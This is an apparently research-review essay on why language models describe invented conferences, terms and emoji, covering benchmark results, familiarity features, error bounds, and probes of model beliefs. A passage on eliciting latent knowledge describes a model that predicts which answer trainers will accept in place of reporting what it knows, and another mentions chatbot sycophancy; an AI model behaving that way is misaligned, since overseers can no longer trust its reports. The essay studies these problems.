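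A denial can be compatible with a definition. A doctor could reasonably say that "levamisole dermatitis" isn't an established term but that it would mean dermatitis caused by levamisole. Nobody can work out what an invented event was from its name in the same way, or at least not when it happened. This may partly explain why Gemini's gap appears for terms and not for entities, and why it defined so many terms but gave dates for hardly any events.

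Llama's reversal has a similar explanation. Jung and Gonen count some replies as abstentions even though they assume the thing exists, because they decline to give the detail, for instance on the grounds that the term didn't appear at any one moment. If Llama accepted a term as real and then replied that nobody knows when it originated, the judge would have recorded an unfounded answer and an abstention, even though Llama accepted the term as real in both replies.

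A model can also deny that something exists and then describe it in the same reply. When Jung and Gonen asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Qwen 3 8B answered that there didn't appear to be such an event, then told a story about a Delta plane and a derailed train near Atlanta in 2017. Of 64 sampled abstentions, 23 contained specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. Abstention rates therefore make models look somewhat more reliable than they are.

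The benchmark also includes rare and common real names. Across eight models and four kinds of question, abstention on invented names correlated strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.755) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). So the models seem to respond to whether a name is unfamiliar rather than to whether the thing exists.

### How a model registers a familiar name

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. Many features respond to one recognisable kind of input.

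They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled something known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four categories. One feature responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

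The researchers tested whether these features affected answers by artificially strengthening them, which is called steering. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar things. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to answer questions about. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it.

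Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which Google had not trained to act as an assistant. The same features influenced refusals in the chat version, so the later training probably linked refusal to a signal that was already in the model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a default refusal that familiar names switch off. Anthropic's account on its Transformer Circuits Thread describes how the model responded to an unknown name in two formats. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with no chat formatting, the model continued with pickleball. Asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. The weights and the name were the same in both cases, but the chat format activated the features for declining, while the most likely next word in the bare sentence was a sport.

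When the researchers strengthened the known-name features in the chat, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they asked about Michael Jordan and weakened the features that signal a known answer, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

Recognising a name is different from knowing the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made Claude decline to answer. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar separation in Arabic, where Gemma 2 2B placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai but steering with the known-name features still worked.

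This mechanism could produce the gap in PhantomBench if the same sense of unfamiliarity is strong enough to change the answer to one question but not the other. "No" is a normal reply to "Is there anything called X?", so a weak signal might be enough. A question about the meaning of X usually gets a definition, so preventing one would take a stronger signal. This is a hypothesis, since neither Anthropic nor Ferrando and colleagues compared direct questions with ones that presuppose X exists.

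### Whether the signal decides the answer

Steering a feature can show that it can change an answer, but not that it normally does. Anthropic noted that its interventions had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activity. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined this problem directly in the two features from Gemma 2 2B.

They reproduced the original effect, with strong steering raising abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unfamiliar things. But when they set the unknown-name feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary text, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pushing the feature far beyond its ordinary range at the same point in the text raised abstention by 12 points. The rest of the original effect presumably came from also steering the words after the name.

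In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown things and copied each feature's value from one question to the other. This reproduced about 12% of the natural difference in abstention for the unknown-name feature and 5% for the known-name feature, and neither effect was clearly above zero. So these features seem to carry little of the information that makes Gemma decline to answer.

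The information does exist somewhere in the model's activations. Che and Li asked about the same thing under a common and a rare name, such as the computer game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was about 11 points higher with the common name. Copying only the known-name feature into the question with the rare name recovered none of that difference, but copying all the activations at that point recovered nearly all of it.

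Measures of familiarity that combine many features do better, though not in the same way in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying such a measure from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it from unknown names eliminated only 7%. Adding the measure was almost enough to make Llama decline, but Llama mostly declined without it too, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the measure reproduced only 27% of the difference, while removing it eliminated 61%.

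*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a much stronger effect in the newer Gemma 4 12B, using questions in Polish about athletes. Shifting the model's activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random shifts of the same size produced garbled text instead of refusals. But each group had only 42 names, and Brzezinka cautions that the experiment doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal normally affects whether it refuses.

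In the other three families of models in Brzezinka's study (Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3), activations also distinguished real names from invented ones, but the largest model in each family didn't refuse once in 1,600 answers. These models had information about which names were unfamiliar but didn't use it to refuse. Gemma 4 did refuse, but its refusal rate depended on the topic, at 52–64% for questions about real people and only 3% for questions about cities.

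*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B between detecting invented things and declining to answer questions about them. The model's activations perfectly distinguished real things from invented ones such as the country of Norlandia, though the name itself may have given that one away. But the direction in those activations that best marked a name as invented was at nearly a right angle to the direction that made the model decline. Amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times caused no additional refusals. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals about the less obviously invented things from 13% to 60%.

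If recognition and declining are separate, training could strengthen the link between them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that one method of additional training made a model refuse unanswerable questions much more reliably, including questions about invented concepts. That method also produced the most refusals on the study's general factual questions, so part of the gain may come from greater caution about everything.

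### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues prove a relation between how often a model produces errors and how well its probabilities separate valid statements from errors. They start with a base model that assigns a probability to every text in a finite set of plausible ones. Some texts are valid and the others are errors, and |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of each. The training text contains no errors. To turn the model into a yes-or-no classifier, they count a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. They then test the classifier on an equal mixture of valid texts, drawn as in training, and errors picked uniformly at random. The result is

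err ≥ 2 × err_valid − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_valid is the share of test texts that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Half of the test texts are valid and half are errors, so 2 × err_valid is the probability of rejecting a valid text plus the share of errors accepted. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The probability of rejecting a valid text is at most δ more than the model's total probability for all rejected texts. The rejected texts are the rejected errors and at most |*V*| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.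 Adding these bounds proves that 2 × err_valid ≤ err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ.

For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.003. If the classifier is wrong 30% of the time and δ is 0.02, at least 57% of the birthdays the model generates are wrong. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, |*V*|/|*E*| is 1, and the right-hand side of the inequality can't be above zero. The inequality therefore puts no lower limit on errors about whether a conference exists, but it can put a high one on errors about when the conference was founded.

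It is tempting to infer that a model which correctly denies that a conference exists shouldn't invent a description of it. In fact, if the classifier made no mistakes, the model would generate errors with a probability of at most δ, so in a well-calibrated base model the two abilities do go together. But the classifier is a cut-off on the probability of a whole text, and a chatbot's "no" is a text that it generates. Companies also train chatbots further, which can make δ larger. The contradictions in PhantomBench are therefore compatible with the theorem. (This version leaves out prompts, which a more general theorem in the same paper includes.)

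Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that errors can be practically unavoidable even when a model isn't calibrated. They assume that true statements are rare and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, a model that produces statements outside its training text will, with high probability, produce some false ones, and more training text alone doesn't fix this.

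The paper's definition of truth works better for descriptions than for denials. A statement counts as a fact only if it could appear in the source of the training text, such as Wikipedia. Since nobody writes that Methods in Intelligent Human does not exist, a correct denial would count as a hallucination.

### The seahorse emoji

Models such as GPT-5 contradicted themselves in the reverse order with the seahorse emoji. When asked directly, they said it existed, but then they couldn't produce it. Theia Vogel investigated this in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, which duncan.dev quotes.

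The likely reason is how a model chooses tokens. Brian Huang, quoted on the blog wjst.de, explains that a model about to write "hello" builds an internal state close to the one that stands for the token "hello". A final step compares this state with all the available tokens and favours the closest matches. For a seahorse emoji, the model builds a state that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". This would work if the emoji existed, but since it doesn't, the closest match is an emoji of another animal.

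Until that final step, the model may have no sign that anything is wrong. Once the wrong animal is in the text, though, the model can read it and notice the mistake. In one of Opper's polls on this question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes, printed a squid, recognised that it was a squid, and concluded that there probably wasn't a seahorse emoji.

There is no such check when a model describes an invented conference. The model can name topics, a founding year and a host city, so nothing goes visibly wrong.

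Futurism took ChatGPT's behaviour as a sign of its tendency to please users. That tendency might explain why ChatGPT kept trying, but it explains less well why ChatGPT corrected itself, because no user had complained about the squid. A false belief about which emoji exist explains both why it said yes and why it tried to print the emoji.

More recent answers are mixed, although the correct one is still no. Unicode rejected a proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018. In one of Opper's polls, all six models, including GPT-5.4, answered no. In another, only Kimi K2.5 answered yes, and it gave the emoji's code number as U+1F9AC, which is the bison's. Grok 4.20 gave the same number but a different year. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no in a poll where GPT-5 answered yes.

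The polls are undated, record one answer per model, and don't include the strongest models of December 2026. They do show that a newer model can get a question wrong that an older one got right, since Claude Opus 4 correctly answered no.

### Believing it or going along with it

A model that describes Methods in Intelligent Human may believe that the conference exists, or it may only be going along with a user who seems to believe it. People often go along with what a speaker assumes. If a colleague says she is late because her sister's car broke down, listeners who didn't know she had a sister assume that she does. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation in 1979. When a remark depends on an assumption, the people in the conversation usually start making that assumption, within limits, unless someone objects.

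On this reading, "What does Methods in Intelligent Human cover?" presupposes that the conference exists, and the model accepts this for the sake of the conversation. Asking directly whether the conference exists doesn't presuppose that it does, so the model can answer from what it has learned. This would explain why GPT-OSS 20B rarely accepted invented names when asked directly but readily supplied dates and places for them. It would also remove most of the contradiction, because accepting something for the sake of a conversation is different from believing it.

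But accommodation can explain only why the model accepts that the conference exists, not why it invents the topics. A person who has never heard of a conference might accept that it exists, but would then admit to not knowing what it covers. The invented topics may come from a habit of guessing, which Kalai and colleagues trace to how developers grade models.

Some of PhantomBench's results also don't fit the idea that a model simply accepts whatever a question assumes. "When was X first introduced?" assumes that X exists at least as much as "What does X mean?" does. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were simply accepting that assumption, it should have given dates for many of the invented terms, but it did so for only 2.3%. A better explanation of its definitions is that it worked out a meaning from the parts of each term. The pattern is also consistent with fragmentation, the idea that a model draws on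 different information for different tasks.

The direct questions may not be neutral either. "Does the term X actually exist?" suggests some doubt, and a model might respond to that doubt as much as to the name. Part of the gap could then come from models going along with the doubt in one question and the confidence in the other, in which case neither answer would be a good guide to what the model believes.

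The belief reading is most plausible when a model says a thing exists without encouragement. When asked directly, Gemma 3 12B said that nearly half of the invented entities existed, so its descriptions of them mostly agree with its other answers. A bias towards answering yes could produce the same figures, and the published examples of the existence questions can't rule this out because they don't include opposites such as "Is X made up?" The seahorse emoji is a stronger case for belief, since the models also acted on their answer by trying to print it.

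A tester could distinguish the two readings by asking for the same details without assuming that the thing exists: "If there is a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human, what does it cover? If there isn't, say so." A model that was only going along with the user should then describe far fewer invented conferences, while one that believed they existed should describe about as many as before. The test also needs obscure real conferences, because a model that became more cautious about everything would describe fewer invented ones too.

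## Whether measurements inside the model find a stable answer

A model that describes Methods in Intelligent Human because a user asked may still contain the information that the name is unfamiliar. Asking more questions may not reveal this, because training has shaped those answers too. If trainers reward answers that look right to them, a fluent description can easily get a higher reward than an admission of ignorance, since few trainers will know whether an obscure conference exists.

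In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this difficulty the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to report what it knows when its training rewards answers that look right. A model could report what it knows, or it could predict which answer the trainers would accept. Both policies earn the same reward when the trainers judge correctly, but predicting their verdict earns more when they are mistaken. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) adds that larger models probably won't solve this by themselves, because the problem comes from what training rewards rather than from what the models can do.

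Researchers have therefore tried to read the model's activations directly instead of relying on its answers. If the readings indicated "no such conference" for every wording of the question while the answers changed, that would support the view that the model has one belief and reports it badly.

### How a linear probe works

When a model processes "The city of Surat is located in India", each layer (a stage of the computation) produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. Researchers often use the list for the last token. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, explains that they do this because information flows forwards through the text, so only the last token has received it from all the others.

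A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a value between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*)))

Here the *z*s are the model's activations, the *w*s are the probe's weights, and *b* is its constant. For example, if the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.3, and the constant is −0.5, then the total is 0.8 and the probe outputs 0.69.

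To train the probe, researchers label a list of statements as true or false and run them through the model. A program then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's outputs are close to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. In a simpler version, the weights are the difference between the average activations for the true statements and for the false ones. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, Marks and colleagues found that this version worked at least as well on new material. Pushing the activations along the direction given by these weights also changed which statements the model judged to be true.

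The test uses statements that the probe has never seen, preferably on another subject. In an experiment described in Levinstein and Herrmann's post, Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. A probe that passes this test has picked up something more general than facts about cities, but it could be any property, including truth, that true statements on all six subjects happen to share.

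### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to find out what a model knows and people don't, because people have to supply them. Burns and colleagues therefore developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true.

The method starts by writing out each question twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and recording the activations for both versions. From every yes version it subtracts the average of all the yes versions, and it treats the no versions in the same way. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last. Then it trains a linear probe to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

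loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

For a question about whether X exists, *p*⁺ is the probe's output for "X exists" and *p*⁻ is its output for "X does not exist". Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.4. They should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency part of the loss is (0.7 − (1 − 0.4))² = 0.01. The confidence part is the square of the smaller output, 0.4² = 0.16, which brings the loss to 0.17. To answer the question, CCS averages 0.7 with 1 − 0.4, which gives 0.65, or yes.

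Without the confidence part, a probe could output 0.5 for everything and have a loss of zero. But that part also penalises reasonable doubt. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are consistent but add 0.16 to the loss, while 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude in their post that a CCS output is not the model's credence. If a model is unsure whether a conference exists, this training still pushes the probe towards a confident answer.

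The loss also doesn't determine whether the outputs imply that X exists. Outputs of 0.01 for "X exists" and 0.99 for "X does not exist" also have a loss of 0.0001, though they imply that X does not exist. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation of the outputs was more accurate on the test questions, so the accuracy they report for a probe can't fall below 50%.

CCS was tested on six models and ten sets of questions, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the material, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, typically by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

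Another of their experiments comes closer to testing what happens when a model changes its answer. The researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, to push the model toward continuing the pattern. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the information stayed in place and only the reporting got worse. But this is only one model, and the figures are averages. On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the same basic design as today's chatbots, CCS was right just 61.7% of the time.

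### What else the probes could have found

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question satisfies it. For example, a probe could output 1 for "X exists" and 0 for "X does not exist" whenever the name X contains the word "Methods", and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0. This probe would output 1 for "Methods in Intelligent Human exists", and the loss would not penalize that answer.

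The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then used CCS to train probes to identify the positive reviews. CCS did no better than chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added, some with 100% accuracy.

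The next experiment used a more realistic addition to the prompts, a person's opinion. Each prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive, or that she thought it was negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review itself was positive or negative. Even an opinion that the text only implied could cause errors. In one set of prompts, Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted a wrong answer for new texts about companies, even though Alice had not yet answered.

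A user who asks what Methods in Intelligent Human covers plays much the same part as Alice. The question implies that the user thinks the conference exists, and a probe might read that opinion and not the model's. (Farquhar and colleagues point out that their Alice result has a duller explanation too. The probe may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.)

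The logical consistency that CCS requires may also matter less than it seems. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with a standard method that ignores consistency and looks for the largest remaining difference between the activations. The two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS removes the difference between the yes and no versions and then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent feature, but sometimes another feature is more prominent.

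Labelling the training data with the right answers protects against some of these distractions, and a probe trained this way did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But labelled probes have failed in other ways. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from 2023, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly after the researchers added all the positive versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with 550 labelled negations from another subject.

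A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%. To score lower, a probe must respond to something that adding "doesn't" leaves unchanged. It might respond to how familiar the combination of main words is, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are a familiar combination with or without a negation. On positive sentences, such a probe would give the same results as one that detected truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on the same kind of material. Their linear probes reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were right only 53–56% of the time. This is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' proof, which allows a probe to satisfy the loss almost perfectly while barely distinguishing true statements from false ones.

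### What later probes repaired

Some of these failures may have come from how the researchers took their readings. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last token and three late layers (52, 56 and 60). A commenter on their post reported that the best layer in a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, was layer 22 of 80, and suggested averaging over all the tokens because single readings are noisy.

More recent probes include changes of this kind. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, uses a probe that takes every token as input, at the layer that works best on a separate set of statements. The probe is trained on about as many negated statements as positive ones. It can label a statement true, false, or neither, while older probes could only label it true or false. The third label is for statements about invented things, such as "The city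 of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which a model should neither accept nor reject.

Training a probe on negations fixes its failures on negations, but it may still fail on other unfamiliar constructions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers a more hopeful hypothesis, that success on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. The paper tests this by training probes on positive statements about six topics and testing them on the negated versions, using Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. If the hypothesis is right, the failures on LLaMA 30b are partly due to the model itself. However, the paper uses a modest standard for success, since a probe only had to rank true statements above false ones more often than chance.

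For CCS, *Cluster-norm* proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. If the reviews ending in "Banana" form one group and those ending in "Shed" another, normalising removes the difference between the groups before the probe can learn it. A character's opinion is harder to separate from the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many kinds of people, because this helps predict what those people write, and anyone's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

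Newer probes are also calibrated, or adjusted on separate statements so that their outputs match how often they are right. If 90% of the statements with a certain reading are true, the calibrated output for that reading is 0.9. This number describes the probe's reliability and may not match the model's confidence, since the model could be certain about all of those statements and wrong about a tenth of them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad likewise describe their outputs as estimates, not direct observations, of the model's credences.

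### How easily the readings change

The 2025 study that compared Bikini Bottom with Norminsk examined the models' internals as well as their answers. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with statements about invented things, such as Norminsk, counted as true. They counted how many of the actually true statements were classified as true by the first probe but not by the second. They repeated this with statements about fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom, and compared the results with the effect of placing such statements before a question. The table gives the true statements that lost their classification as a percentage of all the true statements, across all the models.

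| Subject | Probe, invented things | Probe, fictional things | Answers, invented things | Answers, fictional things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Medical uses of drugs | 4.5 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Definitions of words | 32.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

In the probe results too, relabelling invented things as true caused more disruption than relabelling fictional ones. For cities, however, relabelling random noise as true made the probe withdraw 1.8% of its earlier judgments, almost as many as relabelling invented cities did.

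These percentages understate the changes in the answers, because a model can only withdraw statements it first accepted. The models had accepted 61% of the true statements about cities, and withdrew 59% of those after reading about invented things. For word definitions, they withdrew 53% of the statements they had accepted. By this measure, the models' answers were most stable for word definitions, but when measured by probe, word definitions were by far the least stable subject.

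The two tests can disagree because they change different things. The test of answers gives the model new text, which changes its activations, while the probe test changes only the researchers' labels. The figure of 32.7% therefore means that true and invented definitions lie so close together in the activations that a probe can't include the invented ones without losing many of the true ones. It doesn't mean that a third of the model's beliefs collapsed.

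Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad studied stability while keeping the labels fixed. They ask whether a model's support for a claim survives when the claim appears alongside others that the model doesn't reject. In their example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" when each is considered alone, but it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. This makes its support for "Oslo is in Norway" more fragile.

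They call their measure graded belief stability. For a claim *P* that the probe classifies as true,

γ(*P*) = (number of other statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other statements *x*)

The statements *x* are those that the probe classifies as "true" or "neither". A second probe estimates Pr(*P* | *x*), the probability of *P* given *x*, from the sentence "Given *x*, *P*." The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the claims that count as beliefs.

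As a made-up example, suppose the threshold is 0.45 and there are four other statements. If the probability of the Paris claim stays between 0.85 and 0.90 given each of them, its stability is 4/4 = 1. If the probability of the Oslo claim is 0.86, 0.91 and 0.83 given three of them but 0.40 given "Oslo is in Sweden", its stability is 3/4 = 0.75. The threshold can be quite low because a claim counts as a belief whenever "true" is the most probable of three verdicts, which can happen with a probability just over a third.

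The researchers tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. They averaged the stability of each model's beliefs, and the median of these averages was 0.88 for locations of cities, 0.71 for medical uses and 0.74 for word definitions. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. A claim's probability alone accounted for less than half of the differences in stability between claims, and the same claims tended to be unusually fragile across models.

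That agreement could mean that the models share a real pattern of beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that it could also come from using the same statements and the same type of probe on every model. The labels for the second probe add to this concern because they mark "Given *x*, *P*" as true whenever *P* is true, unless *x* is false. Training therefore teaches the probe to ignore most of the statements that come first, and a low score may be partly due to the extra words making *P* harder to read.

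Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tested whether stability matters for behaviour by pairing beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each claim was true, then challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. They recorded the probability of the model's original answer at each step and averaged the sizes of the three changes. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.80, then 0.85, then 0.70, the average change would be about 0.12.

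The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Fair coin tosses would give 30 or more heads out of 36 about 3 or 4 times in 100,000, but that comparison assumes independence, and the models judged overlapping sets of statements. The differences were also small, with medians of 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for medical uses and 2.2 for definitions. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and entirely below zero in one.

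The main analysis includes only beliefs for which the model's first answer matched the probe's reading. That is a sensible way to study resistance to pressure, but it leaves out cases where the probe reads "true" and the model answers no. The scores also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. Another method ranked the claims similarly but pushed most of the scores towards 1, so 0.88 is not a fixed property of the models.

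A similar pattern appears without any probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, measured whether a model's answers about a fact fit its answers to closely related questions. For a conference, the related questions might cover its host city, organisers and publications. When the answers fit together, the model was more likely to keep them after the researchers added distracting context. This measurement is useful for commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't read.

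### Attention heads and the four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, set out to test Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They probed the residual stream and individual attention heads in models of the same general design as current chatbots. The residual stream is the running total of activations to which every layer adds its results. Attention heads are small components that each carry information from some tokens to others.

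In large models, the probes separated true statements from false ones well. Shifting a model's activations along a probe's direction reliably changed its behavior, and probes trained on varied material found a direction that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think this supports attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays.

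Their findings address part of the earlier criticism. A probe that had picked up an irrelevant feature, like bananas and sheds, would be unlikely to change a model's judgments so reliably. But changing behaviour by pushing on a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses it, as Che and Li's work on familiar names showed. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad obtained a comparable result on coherence. At most 0.21% of their pairs of statements obeyed the rules of probability exactly, but adjustments of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points were typically enough to make the others obey them.

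### A belief, a familiar name or the researchers' labels

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 for "true" at the end of the question "Is there a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human?", while the model answers yes in only 60% of sessions. Identical prompts produce practically identical activations up to that point, so the probe would give the same reading in every session even if it detected only the letter M. The stable reading therefore doesn't show that the model has a stable belief about the conference.

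A real test is to vary the wording of the question and compare the probe's reading with the yes-rate. If the two rise and fall together, the probe may have found only the answer the model is about to give. If the reading stays at 0.9 while the yes-rate ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the model holds some information that its answers don't consistently express. That information would count as a belief only if it also met the condition of use, meaning that altering it changed the answers.

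Even a steady reading could reflect familiarity with the name and not a belief that the thing exists. The three-way probe has a version of this problem. All its training examples of "neither" contain invented names, so it could learn that "neither" means an unfamiliar name, without registering whether the model suspends judgment. Statements in which truth and familiarity come apart can help:

| Statement | If the probe reads belief | If the probe reads familiarity |
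|---|---|---|
| Paris exists | True | High |
| Paris does not exist | False | High |
| Bikini Bottom is a real town | False | High |
| Norminsk exists | False or neither | Low |
| Norminsk does not exist | True or neither | Low |

It is harder to rule out that a probe is tracking the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann stress that a probe learns to predict the labels, which match the truth only if the researchers got them all right. The labels might better match something else, such as what people commonly believe or what appears in many textbooks. Even correct labels may differ from what the model takes to be true, which is what researchers want to find here. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

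Suppose an open model answers that there is a seahorse emoji, however the question is worded. No such emoji exists, but a probe that reads the model's beliefs should still output "true". Researchers who grade the probe against the facts would count this as an error, and if they trained the probe on the corrected label, it would learn to track the facts instead of the model's beliefs. Studies of model beliefs therefore need some statements about which the model is consistently wrong.

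For famous cities, there is fairly good evidence that the model has something like a belief. Probes trained on some subjects work on others, altering the representations they find changes the model's judgments, and the readings mostly stay the same when other statements are added. For obscure or invented names, familiarity is the simpler explanation of the readings. A probe might read "true" for Methods in Intelligent Human only because the name is made of well-known parts. A steady "neither" would be more informative, provided the probe had passed the tests in the table, because the model would then have no settled judgment that its answers could misreport.

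## Whether one degree of belief predicts what a model says and does

Researchers can also test for belief without looking inside a model, by checking whether attributing a belief to it helps predict what it does. Interpretationists think this is the only test that matters. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

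Suppose we attribute to a model a credence of 0.1 that a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human exists. A rational agent with that credence would usually deny that the conference exists and would leave it out of a travel plan. It would refuse to bet on the conference at even odds but accept a bet at 20 to 1, because its expected gain would be 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points for each point staked. If the model responds in all four ways, the single credence of 0.1 has predicted what it says and does. But no single credence explains why a model would deny that the conference exists and then bet on it at even odds.

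The definition doesn't specify how good the predictions have to be. Smolin and Wilder, who wrote the paper, acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the predictions and still deny that the model believes anything.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) tested nine models on three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the model read a description of a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

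The models answered 16 prompts about each case, at temperature 1. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, with the answer given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these presented four thresholds in three ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, another described missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and a third offered a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. Someone who only cares about the expected result should make the same decision in all three.

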